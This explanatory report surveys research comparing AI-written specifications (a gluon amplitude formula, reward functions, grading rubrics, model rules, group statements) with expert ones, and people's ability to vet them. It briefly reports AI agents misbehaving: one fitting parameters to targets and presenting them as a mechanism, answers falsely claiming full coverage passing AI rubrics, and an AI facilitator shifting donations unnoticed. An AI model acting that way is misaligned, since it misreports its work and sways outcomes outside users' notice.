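AI's best-known contribution to a physics formula in early 2026 involved no measurements. Gluons are particles that carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists calculate the probability of a collision between gluons from a quantity called the scattering amplitude. Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, which describes how it spins relative to its motion. A standard argument shows that the amplitude is zero at the first level of approximation if exactly one of four or more gluons has minus helicity.

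Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) show in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* that the argument has a gap. The argument requires a choice that becomes impossible when the gluons' momenta line up in a way they call half-collinear. In that case the amplitude can be nonzero, and it follows from a rule that builds the result for many gluons from the results for fewer.

The results quickly become unwieldy. The amplitude for four gluons is half the sum of two terms, each +1 or −1, and the amplitude for six has 32 terms. But when one minus gluon decays into several plus gluons, the expressions simplify to a single product, and GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured a formula of this kind for any number of gluons. A newer internal OpenAI model then proved it. The physicists checked the formula by hand against the original rule and confirmed that it satisfies several other conditions amplitudes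 must meet.

According to OpenAI's announcement, the physicists had worked out the cases up to six gluons, and GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them and found the pattern. People supplied the problem, the notation and the examples, and existing theory determined whether a proposed formula equalled the amplitude. The task was more like finding a loop invariant than discovering a law from data. The result can't be tested in an ordinary experiment, because these half-collinear gluons exist only for complex-valued momenta or in a space with two time dimensions.

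The result has held up and led to further results. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) gives a corresponding result for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. With five gravitons, the general expression expands into 44 terms, but in a special region it reduces to a product of three factors. In August, *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) cited the nonzero half-collinear amplitudes as an exception to the usual rule. Guevara and colleagues write that the role of these amplitudes in the wider theory is still unclear.

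### Explanations compared with those of scientists

A formula can be correct without helping anyone understand the subject. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested for understanding directly, on 26 research problems from fields such as neuroscience, astrophysics and nuclear fusion. One problem is to explain why Antarctic ice deforms differently when squeezed and when stretched. AI agents ran experiments in simulators and submitted a mechanism, which is an explanation together with a program that makes predictions. Two other AI models judged whether the mechanism satisfied basic scientific constraints and how many of 306 insights it supported.

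| Author of the mechanisms | Accuracy of predictions | Insights supported | Problems with a broken constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |

Geng and colleagues write in their abstract that the agents surpass scientists on prediction, but in these results the best agents were slightly behind scientists on prediction and far behind on insight.

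Part of that gap comes from how the test was designed. Each agent had four hours and one graphics processor per problem, while the scientists' results are the published state of the field. Many of the 306 insights also come from the scientists' own papers, and an agent got no credit for finding something the experts hadn't listed. But the experts who read some of the submissions thought the AI judges were too generous. A fusion expert rated Claude Fable 5.1's work the best of the submissions reviewed, but closer to a master's student's than to a researcher's.

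The experts' comments also describe failures that can't have come from the scoring. In a problem about how worms search for food, an agent adjusted the strength of nerve connections until the output matched the target, then presented the adjusted numbers as the mechanism. In a fusion problem, Claude Fable 5.1 suspected that one of its results was an artefact of the simulation but didn't run the experiment that would have shown whether it was.

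### Who chose the question

AI has most clearly overtaken experts where prediction is the only goal. One example is scaling laws, which are formulas for how an AI model's performance changes with its size and training data. Developers use them to forecast the results of expensive training runs from cheap ones. *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, introduces an agent that improves the formula and the method of fitting its constants at the same time. The agent's laws extrapolated more accurately than the human-derived ones on every task.

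In each comparison with experts, people had set the terms.

| Subject | Who chose the problem and variables? | What counted as success? | How did AI do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of people, rats and flies | Researchers | Predicting choices | Better than experts' models |
| Scaling laws | Researchers | Extrapolating accurately | Better than human-derived laws |
| Formulas from current research | Researchers, from published work | Predicting unseen data | About level with the best published formulas |
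| Gluon scattering | Physicists | Agreement with established theory | Found and proved a new formula |
| EurekaBench | Experts in each field | Prediction and insight | Nearly level on prediction, well behind on insight |

Geng and colleagues measured how much it helps when people also specify what an explanation should cover. On two problems, they gave Claude Fable 5.1 the list of insight questions in advance. The insight part of its score rose by 32.5 points on one problem and 15.8 on the other. A general instruction to find a mechanism useful for future research raised it by 10.0 and 7.9 points. The agent could therefore answer many of the questions when given them, but had not come up with them itself. Scientists studying a new phenomenon have no such list, and writing one is part of the discovery.

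## Objectives and values: rewards, grading criteria and group statements

No instrument can measure whether an answer is helpful or whether a statement expresses what a group of people think, so human judgement is the standard for checking descriptions of objectives and values. AI systems now write many of these descriptions, including rewards for training robots and criteria for grading other AI systems, and researchers have compared some of them with ones written by people.

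### Rewards written as code

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn more reward, and the reward function can be a short program. If a robot hand earns a point only for finishing its task, an untrained hand may never earn one, and then it has nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore write rewards that give partial credit, such as a little for moving closer to the object. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners in which 89% said that the rewards they had designed were sub-optimal.

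Their system, also called Eureka, has GPT-4 write the reward:

1. GPT-4 reads a short description of the task and the code of the simulated world, and writes 16 candidate rewards.
2. The system trains a robot on each candidate that runs, and measures how well the robot does the task.
3. GPT-4 receives the best candidate, with a summary of how each part of it changed during training, and writes 16 revisions.

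Eureka makes five separate searches of five rounds each, considering 400 candidates per task in total. The summary helps because a task score alone doesn't show which part of a reward is at fault. On one set of tasks, removing the summary lowered the average score by 28.6%.

One of the paper's examples is a reward for turning an object to a target position. An early version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand could get more reward by keeping its fingers away. The revision gave more reward for a smaller distance and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

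Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards on 29 simulated tasks with rewards written by experts, the researchers who had designed the tasks. Eureka did at least as well on all nine tasks in one collection and on 15 of 20 in another. Their headline claim is that Eureka outperforms experts on 83% of tasks, but that is 24 of 29, so the figure seems to include ties. The experts had an advantage because the training settings suited their rewards, but Eureka also had one because it could check every candidate against the same measure that decided the final result.

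People had chosen that measure in advance, and for most of the tasks it was whether the robot succeeded. Eureka's rewards therefore resemble loop invariants, which help to reach a goal that somebody else has set. Many of Eureka's rewards had little in common with the experts' rewards, and a few tended to go up when the experts' went down but still produced better robots. Eureka also did better when it started from a human reward than from nothing. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which variables matter but are less good at combining them.

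In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run, once with Eureka's best reward and once with a reward that GPT-4 had revised after a person described what was wrong with the robot's movements. The robot trained with the revised reward was slower, but a large majority of the 20 people who watched videos of both preferred it. Its gait was safer and more stable, qualities that the task measure did not include.

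### Rubrics for answers that no program can score

Developers have since used similar methods to train language models themselves. For open-ended tasks, such as giving health advice, they can replace the reward function with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria with a weight for each. Another model checks which criteria an answer meets. If the weights are 5, 3 and 1 and the answer fails only the second criterion, it scores 6 out of 9.

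A rubric is a specification of a good answer to one request. Experts write the most trusted ones, but this is slow, and some collections have needed hundreds of physicians or bankers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes training models on medical and science questions with rubrics that AI had written from reference answers. Using the same generic criteria for every question worked less well, because they missed what each question specifically required.

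Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written rubrics with human ones in *RubricBench*. They collected 1,147 requests, each with two answers and a record of which answer people preferred. For each request, two people independently wrote rubrics without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined them. AI judges then tried to pick the preferred answer with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the human one. The table gives the accuracy of four of the seven judges.

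| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

All seven judges did 22 to 28 percentage points better with the human rubric than with their own. Neither writing more rubrics nor revising them repeatedly closed the gap.

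Guessing would score 50%, and some judges did worse because the pairs are deliberately misleading. In many pairs, the worse answer is longer, tidier or more confident. Zhang and colleagues selected others because AI judges had reasoned badly about them. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests. The models also date from early 2026 or before.

### What the AI rubrics missed and added

Zhang and colleagues compared the criteria from five AI methods with criteria written by people. The methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human criterion. The method that recovered the most started from broad criteria that people wrote. An unmatched criterion isn't always a mistake, since the human rubrics list only essentials. But in a separate rating of individual criteria, 17.9% of the AI criteria and 10.1% of the human ones were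 in the lowest category for necessity.

One user asked for a Java program to convert database queries from SQL to another query language and "to handle all the cases". Handling every case is unrealistic, and the human rubric required the answer to say so and to state which cases it covers. The AI rubric required the answer to cover all the cases and to use a particular software library that the user hadn't mentioned. A judge using the AI rubric rejected an honest answer that covered part of the problem and accepted one that falsely claimed to cover everything.

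Another user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The AI rubric checked the arithmetic for whatever rate the answer assumed, and so favoured an answer that assumed 3%. A single deposit of 120,000 grows to about 291,000 at 3% but 689,000 at 6%, so the assumption matters. Still, some users would prefer an example with a stated assumption to a question, so the human rubric is partly a matter of taste.

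The gap was widest on the safety pairs, where judges with AI-written rubrics chose the preferred answer 25% to 39% of the time and those with human rubrics did so 89% to 95% of the time. The human rubrics specified when to refuse a request. The requests themselves don't contain that policy, so part of the gap may come from the models not applying a particular policy rather than from poor judgement.

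Training a model to write rubrics can cause other omissions. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), reinforcement learning made a rubric-writing model drop explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and add generic ones, such as accuracy. A bad rubric can also be worse than none. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), simple AI-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on another set of comparisons from 55.6% to 42.9%.

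*RUBAS* (2026) reports a more favourable result. On 200 examples from safety training for AI agents, rubrics written by three AI models produced broadly the same pattern of scores as a reference rubric. The reference was generally stricter, which suggests that the AI rubrics missed some faults. But people had revised the reference rather than written it independently, so some agreement was likely.

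### Improving the rubrics

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses sample answers to find gaps in a rubric. GPT-5.1 writes five drafts, and the system keeps the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's answers from a weak model's. A model then writes deliberately poor answers whose faults the rubric might miss. A reviewer lists the faults, and each relevant one that the rubric misses becomes a new criterion. Finally, the system removes criteria that the weak model meets noticeably more often than the strong one.

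To test the result, Tkachenko and colleagues ranked answers from eight models, once with the AI rubric and once with an expert's. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. First drafts had reached 0.36. Two experts working separately wouldn't agree perfectly either. The AI rubrics would be close to expert level if the experts' rankings had a correlation of 0.5, but far behind if it were 0.9.

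Some of the expert rubrics were also faulty. Tkachenko and colleagues left out the chemistry part of one collection because its criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision. In HealthBench, a collection of health conversations, they found that the human-written answers did not score highly under the physicians' own rubrics. Either those answers were weak or the rubrics required things that experts don't normally think worth including.

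AI rubrics can still be useful for training. Tkachenko and colleagues used Rubricon's rubrics to train a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 1,204 health questions. Its score on 500 other questions, graded against physician-written criteria, rose by 20.5%. The rubrics had some expert help, because Rubricon was given a human-written answer to each training question. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the rubrics, and expect this to take far less time than writing them.

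As with program specifications, a score for agreement with experts can't show that AI surpasses them. RubricBench's main test could have shown this, because it scores both AI-written and human-written rubrics against people's preferences between answers. The AI-written rubrics did clearly worse.

### Faults in the rules for AI behaviour

A rubric covers one request, but the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for its models, has to cover every request they receive. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used AI to look for faults in such rules. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values that Claude models express in conversation, and had three models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph assuring a company's board, without caveats,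 that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. A model has to choose between following the instruction and giving sound business advice.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 of these requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The twelve models' answers differed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

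Models that learn from the same clear rule should behave alike, so disagreement between them may mean that the rule is unclear. To test this, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had three AI judges decide whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec, then the only detailed public document of its kind. All five models failed on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they mostly agreed. If very different answers all break the rules, there may be no acceptable answer.

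Some rules conflict in this way. One requires models to assume that users have good intentions, and others require them to avoid giving out dangerous information. Suppose a user asks for information that has a legitimate use in research but could cause harm. Answering may break the safety rules, but refusing breaks the rule about good intentions. A specification that rejects every answer is unsound because it rejects the best one too.

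In other cases the rules are too permissive. When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The judges found all of these answers compliant, so the rules don't distinguish a helpful refusal from an unhelpful one.

The judges often disagreed too. Any two gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied it. One judge passed the answer because everything in it was accurate, and another failed it because leaving out well-established theories was misleading. Such disagreements help locate ambiguous rules, but they also make the failure rates less certain, because those rates depend on the same judges.

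*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes a cheaper check that compares the rules with each other. An AI system extracted 405 rules from the Model Spec and flagged 13 possible inconsistencies, for a total of $55.62. People confirmed five and reported them to OpenAI. Reviewing eight false alarms is worthwhile to find five real faults in a document that so many people use.

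Finding a conflict is easier than deciding how to resolve it. In the method that *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes, people still make that decision. A person rules on a case, for example that a harsh message is professional criticism and the system should not flag it. AI rewrites the relevant rules and checks them for conflicts, and the person accepts or rejects the result. Models from different companies then apply the rules to real conversations, and their disagreements show where the rules need more work. Models from one company would be less useful because they share biases and may agree even when a rule is ambiguous.

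These studies are good evidence that AI can find faults people have overlooked in rules. They didn't compare a full set of rules written by AI with one written by people.

### Writing a group's shared view

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) compared AI with people at stating what a group thinks. The AI was Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

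Each member of a small group privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model writes many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose the winning statement. The members can then criticise it, and the system revises it in the same way.

For the comparison, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as a human mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Each group compared one AI statement with one from its mediator, and participants preferred the AI statement 56% of the time.

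The AI statements averaged 126 words and the human ones 105, and length affected the ratings. But participants still agreed more strongly with the AI statements after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate group of 155 raters found the AI statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. There was no significant difference in their ratings of whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

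A preference of 56% to 44% is a modest lead over amateurs, and professional mediators might have done better. But the system used Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, and wrote each statement in seconds, while people took several minutes.

The process also changed people's opinions and moved groups closer to agreement. The larger side's lead over the smaller side on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average. This didn't happen in groups that only read each other's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions still had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

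Tessler and colleagues found similar levels of agreement in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. But that assembly had no human mediators, and no independent team seems to have repeated the comparison with them.

Larger groups may be harder to represent. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested AI summaries of 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. Every model represented people who considered themselves in the minority less well than it represented everyone else. These summaries were made without the Habermas Machine's voting step. Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that this step contributed most to the high ratings, and that a different voting rule could give minorities more weight. Somebody has to choose the rule, and it affects whose views the statement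 reflects.

### Objections to aiming for agreement

Some critics object to the goal itself. Henrik Skaug Sætra argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that people who interact only with a machine aren't deliberating. Deliberation includes conflict and can build trust and respect between opponents, but the experiments didn't measure how participants' attitudes to each other changed. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus.

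Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement. This is a reasonable defence of the statements, but it doesn't answer Sætra's point about relationships, because a mediator that saves people from arguing with each other may also prevent them from learning to get along.

A later experiment gives another reason for caution. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide a real donation budget between charities. An AI system guided the five-minute discussion in most rounds. Participants preferred having it, most often because they felt it made the discussion more inclusive. But participation was no more equal with it, and agreement didn't increase significantly.

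The AI system also shifted some charities' share of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points, although this finding came from an exploratory analysis. Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the system influenced the outcome. People talked live and the AI system guided the conversation instead of writing a joint statement, so this was not a replication of the Habermas Machine. The study does show that people can like an AI mediator without noticing what it has changed.

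### Moral advice

People also rate AI's moral advice highly. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

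In an earlier experiment by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, reported in The Psychologist, 286 people read ten pairs of moral evaluations and tended to rate the AI ones as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. Undergraduates wrote the human evaluations, so this was a much easier test for the AI. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to the style of the AI's language.

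Style could explain some of Dillion and colleagues' result too. A newspaper columnist writes to interest readers as well as to advise one person, and the raters may have preferred plainer or kinder advice. The study's title refers to "perceived" expertise, which is what public ratings can measure. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus advised caution about such research because the column's dilemmas are difficult. Moral advice can't be checked against measurements as a scientific law can.

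### Why a preferred statement may be less accurate

Five neighbours might disagree about closing their street to cars, with three in favour and two wanting to keep it open for deliveries. All five might endorse "we want a safe street that works for everyone", which doesn't mention the disagreement. "Three of us want to close the street and two don't" is more accurate, but it may win less support as a statement of what the group wants. A system that learns to maximise endorsement could therefore learn to write the first statement. The Habermas Machine's training rewarded it for endorsement, though outside raters found its summaries no less fair than the human ones.

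A statement can also change the opinion it is supposed to describe. In one group of Habermas Machine experiments, participants said at the end of 66.6% of rounds that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph. Some had probably learned from the others, and some may have found the statement persuasive. In either case, they were reporting what they thought after reading the statement, so those answers can't show that it matched what they had thought before.

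Even people describing only their own views may prefer an AI version. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), participants wrote a paragraph of opinion and then edited an AI-generated one until they were satisfied. They preferred the AI paragraph in 63% of 4,503 cases. In just over half of those, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own writing. They could be right, since many people find it hard to put an opinion into words. But as the title indicates, AI help also distorted how others perceived the writers and their opinions.

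A study could separate accuracy from preference by asking writers specific questions before they see any AI text. Strangers would then read either the writer's own paragraph or the AI version and predict the writer's answers. If they predicted better from the writer's own paragraph, that paragraph would be the more accurate description, even if the writer preferred the AI version.

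## Experiments with people who must approve a specification

A common proposal is for AI to draft specifications and people to approve them. This approval is a safeguard only if people can tell a good specification from a bad one. Researchers have tested this in a few small experiments, and the results depend on what people were shown.

### Judging rules for a robot

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people to check specifications in signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about behaviour over time. Its main operators mean "always" and "at some point" within a stretch of time. For example, a specification might require a robot to stay at least two squares from its opponents for 20 steps and to reach a flag at some point during those steps.

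The robots played capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Participants saw a starting position and a specification, and decided whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game. The example above is invalid because a robot could satisfy it by reaching the flag and staying there. If participants thought a specification was invalid, they also had to say whether some permitted plan would lose or no plan could satisfy the specification. Each person judged 30 cases and earned more for each correct answer.

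Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who approved everything without reading it would have scored about 50%.

More often than not, people judged a specification valid, even when it allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. They suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, although the task was to make sure that no permitted plan would lose. This is the worse kind of error for an approver because it lets faulty specifications through.

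Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 most familiar participants were very confident, and about as confident when wrong as when right. The other 49 were slightly less confident when wrong, but the difference was too small to be useful. Thirteen people is a small group, but the result suggests that an expert's confidence is poor evidence that a specification is right. Siu and colleagues point out that formal methods experts mostly write and use specifications and may have little practice in checking them by hand.

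Unfamiliar symbols don't explain the low scores either. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three formats. The hard part seems to be working out what a rule permits, even after the symbols have been translated.

### Asking people to show their work

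*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tried to make people think harder. It used a simpler game in which one robot had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming too close to a red player. Participants now chose between only two answers, valid and invalid.

One group only read the specifications. The others had to draw paths for the robot before answering: three winning paths that satisfied the specification to call it valid, or one losing path that satisfied it to call it invalid. Some of them also had a program that showed them whether each path satisfied the specification.

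The readers were right 62% of the time, those who drew paths 66%, and those who drew paths with feedback 67%. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and drawing roughly doubled the time people spent.

Three winning paths don't prove that a specification is valid, although one losing path is enough to prove it invalid. Among people shown an invalid specification, those who wrongly approved it were more likely than those who rejected it to have drawn paths that satisfied it. They could follow the rules, but the paths they picked didn't expose the fault. One participant described a more promising method of imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and then checking whether the rules would stop it.

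### Judging examples instead of rules

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, present TiCoder, a tool whose users judge single examples. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each test with an input and a proposed output. TiCoder runs every test on every program and picks the test that splits the programs most evenly between passing and failing. The user says whether the proposed output is right, and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer. If the split is even, either answer removes half of the programs.

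Lahiri illustrates this with the request "find the shared elements from two lists". One candidate program might keep repeated items, while another might return each shared item once.

| Question to the user | Program that keeps repeats | Program that returns each item once | User's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] give [2,3]? | [2,3] | [2,3] | Yes |
| Should [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] give [2,2]? | [2,2] | [2] | No |

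The first answer is consistent with both programs. The second answer rules out the program that keeps repeats, so the result must be a set, a collection in which each item appears only once. The user didn't need to know that term or notice that the request was ambiguous.

The conclusion depends on the candidates. The second answer rules out only programs that return [2,2] for those two lists, and neither answer determines the order of the results. TiCoder also can't help with a misunderstanding that all the candidates share, because no test of that point will tell them apart.

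In the user study, 15 programmers each worked on three short tasks. Lahiri describes them as professional developers, but nine were in academia. In each task, they had to identify the one correct program among five. The other four had bugs that GPT-3.5 had produced. The programmers did one task without help, one after answering yes or no to two tests, and one after supplying the output for two tests.

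| Help from the tool | Correct evaluations |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Two yes-or-no questions | 84% |
| Two questions in which the user supplies the output | 64% |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the rise to 64% is not. Participants reported less mental effort with either kind of question, and they took no longer. However, each percentage comes from only 15 judgements, and the tool removed one or two faulty programs after a correct answer, so people had fewer left to inspect.

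One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list [1,2,4,6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer accepted it. When participants had to supply the answer themselves, half said 3, the first gap in the list. Some of those who approved 0 might therefore have approved 3 if the tool had proposed it. In another task, however, both tests had wrong outputs, and every participant who had to answer yes or no rejected them.

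If a user answers a question wrongly, TiCoder discards every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip questions.

### Who picks the example

The experiments differ in what people judged and in where the examples came from.

| Experiment | What people judged | Who picked the examples? | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | A rule, with three possible answers | Nobody | 45% |
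| Hurley and colleagues, readers | A rule, with two possible answers | Nobody | 62% |
| Hurley and colleagues, drawing with feedback | A rule, with two possible answers | The participant | 67% |
| Fakhoury and colleagues, no help | Five programs | The participant | 40% |
| Fakhoury and colleagues, yes or no | Two examples, then the remaining programs | The tool | 84% |

The people and tasks were too different to compare the percentages directly, but the table suggests that concrete examples alone are not enough. Hurley and colleagues' participants drew their own paths and did little better than readers. Programmers without TiCoder's questions could run the code on any input, but two who wrote tests for a faulty program never found an input that exposed the bug. The large improvement came when the tool picked examples on which the candidates differed.

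The shared-elements task also shows how a well-chosen example can help. Expert reviewers missed that an empty list satisfies GPT-4's specification, but they would surely have objected if asked whether [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] should give an empty list.

Examples, however, cover very few inputs. Even if every approved example is correct, the list allows any behavior on other inputs. Judging examples is therefore a good way to choose between drafts of a specification, but somebody or something still has to check the general rule.

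### Specialists reading Lean

The best recent evidence on reading general rules comes from *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). AI models wrote Lean specifications for short programming problems, each with one version of the postcondition that is natural to read and another that a computer can run on test cases. A member of the research team with Lean experience then compared 300 of these specifications with the problem descriptions, without help from AI. The reviewer used a checklist with a question for each part of the specification, such as whether the postcondition includes every condition in the description, and had to support each reported error with a test case that exposed it.

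The team also tried to prove that the two versions of each postcondition always agree. Reading and proving uncovered 14 errors in the specifications. Reading alone found nine, proving alone found two, and both methods found the other three. Proving missed nine because in each case both versions contained the same misunderstanding and so agreed.

One of the two errors that the reviewer missed was in a clause of the form "for every *i*, if *i* < *n*, then A exactly when B". Lean groups this as "for every *i*, (if *i* < *n*, then A) exactly when B". When *i* is *n* or more, the part in parentheses is automatically true, so B must be true too. The specification therefore rejected every output, although it looked correct.

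In a second review, two experts checked 100 specifications written by models that the team had trained. All 100 had already passed automatic tests and review by AI judges. The experts judged 90 correct. All ten errors were preconditions that left out limits on the input, such as a guarantee that the answer fits in 32 bits. Both experts checked the same 20 specifications and agreed on all of them, including two they judged wrong.

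So specialists who read short specifications with a checklist can find real faults, including faults that tests and proofs have missed. We can't calculate an accuracy to compare with the 45% for temporal logic, because nobody planted errors in advance and some faults may have escaped every check.

### Aids for reviewers, and what they miss

Translating a formal specification back into plain language is an obvious way to help people check it. The newsletter post *New open tool* describes a program, claimcheck, that does this. A language model translates the formal statement into English without seeing the original requirement, and the program then compares the translation with the requirement. Hiding the requirement matters because a model that had seen it might repeat it instead of describing the formal statement.

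A translation can also hide a fault. A model might translate the badly grouped Lean clause as its author intended, so the reviewer would see a correct English sentence. The automated judge in Ospanov and colleagues' study relied on back-translation, and it accepted many statements that people rejected. Even an accurate translation may not be enough, since Siu and colleagues' participants did no better with English than with formulas.

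In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) present VLP, a tool that describes a generated program in structured English. It produces the description mostly by fixed rules, so that no steps are skipped. A language model then compares the description with the user's request and generates questions about likely mismatches. The team examined 394 bugs in programs by two recent models and judged that a reader could recognise 325 of them from the English description. Most of the rest depended on details of Python and its libraries.

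Eight people, half of them non-programmers, tried VLP, TiCoder and two other tools with GPT-5.4. On longer programs, VLP was more accurate than the faster tools and faster than those of similar accuracy. Participants also rated it the most helpful for finding problems. But these results come from only 16 trials per tool. In a larger test with simulated users, some of VLP's remaining failures involved requirements that were not in the request. Using VLP can also take a lot of attention. For programs based on finance papers, it asked an average of 86 questions per program with GPT-5.4, and about 45% of the questions led to no change in the code.

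Another aid is to generate examples of what a formal rule permits. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that does this for signal temporal logic. The researchers had backgrounds in logic and still found it useful for refining their own formulas about dangerous driving situations. They reported this from experience and did not test it in an experiment.

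Generated examples may miss the case that matters. Wang and colleagues had tested the ten faulty preconditions on random inputs, which rarely reach the limits the preconditions left out. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing reviewers behaviour that only just satisfies a specification, since faults are more likely there. They haven't tested the idea.

A second AI system can also review the first one's work, and AI audits of experts' theorem statements have found mistakes that careful human review missed. But AI reviewers can miss mistakes too. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short Python functions, each with one planted bug. The detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the models used and how obscure the subject was. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five runs, the reviewer raised a different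 concern, about whether the data were in order, and declared the function correct. Running the same reviewer again does little to catch a mistake that it misses every time. These were reviews of code, but the same could happen with specifications.

### From the laboratory to real approvals

All of these experiments used games or short programs, and most had few participants. ter Beek and Ferrari (2022), in *Empirical Formal Methods*, note that empirical studies of formal methods are rare and laboratory experiments have limited realism. Researchers have often assumed that people can read formal rules. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was easy for people to interpret, and none had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

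Other studies measure how well people write specifications and proofs with help, which is a different skill from judging them. In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), students working in the verification language Dafny averaged 17.39 points with ChatGPT and 9.36 without it. One student went from 0 points to 19 but had little confidence in the better answer and didn't feel able to judge it. The study doesn't show whether students would have noticed a wrong specification from ChatGPT.

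The experiments also didn't use current models. The temporal-logic experiments didn't involve language models, and the bugs in the TiCoder study came from GPT-3.5. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

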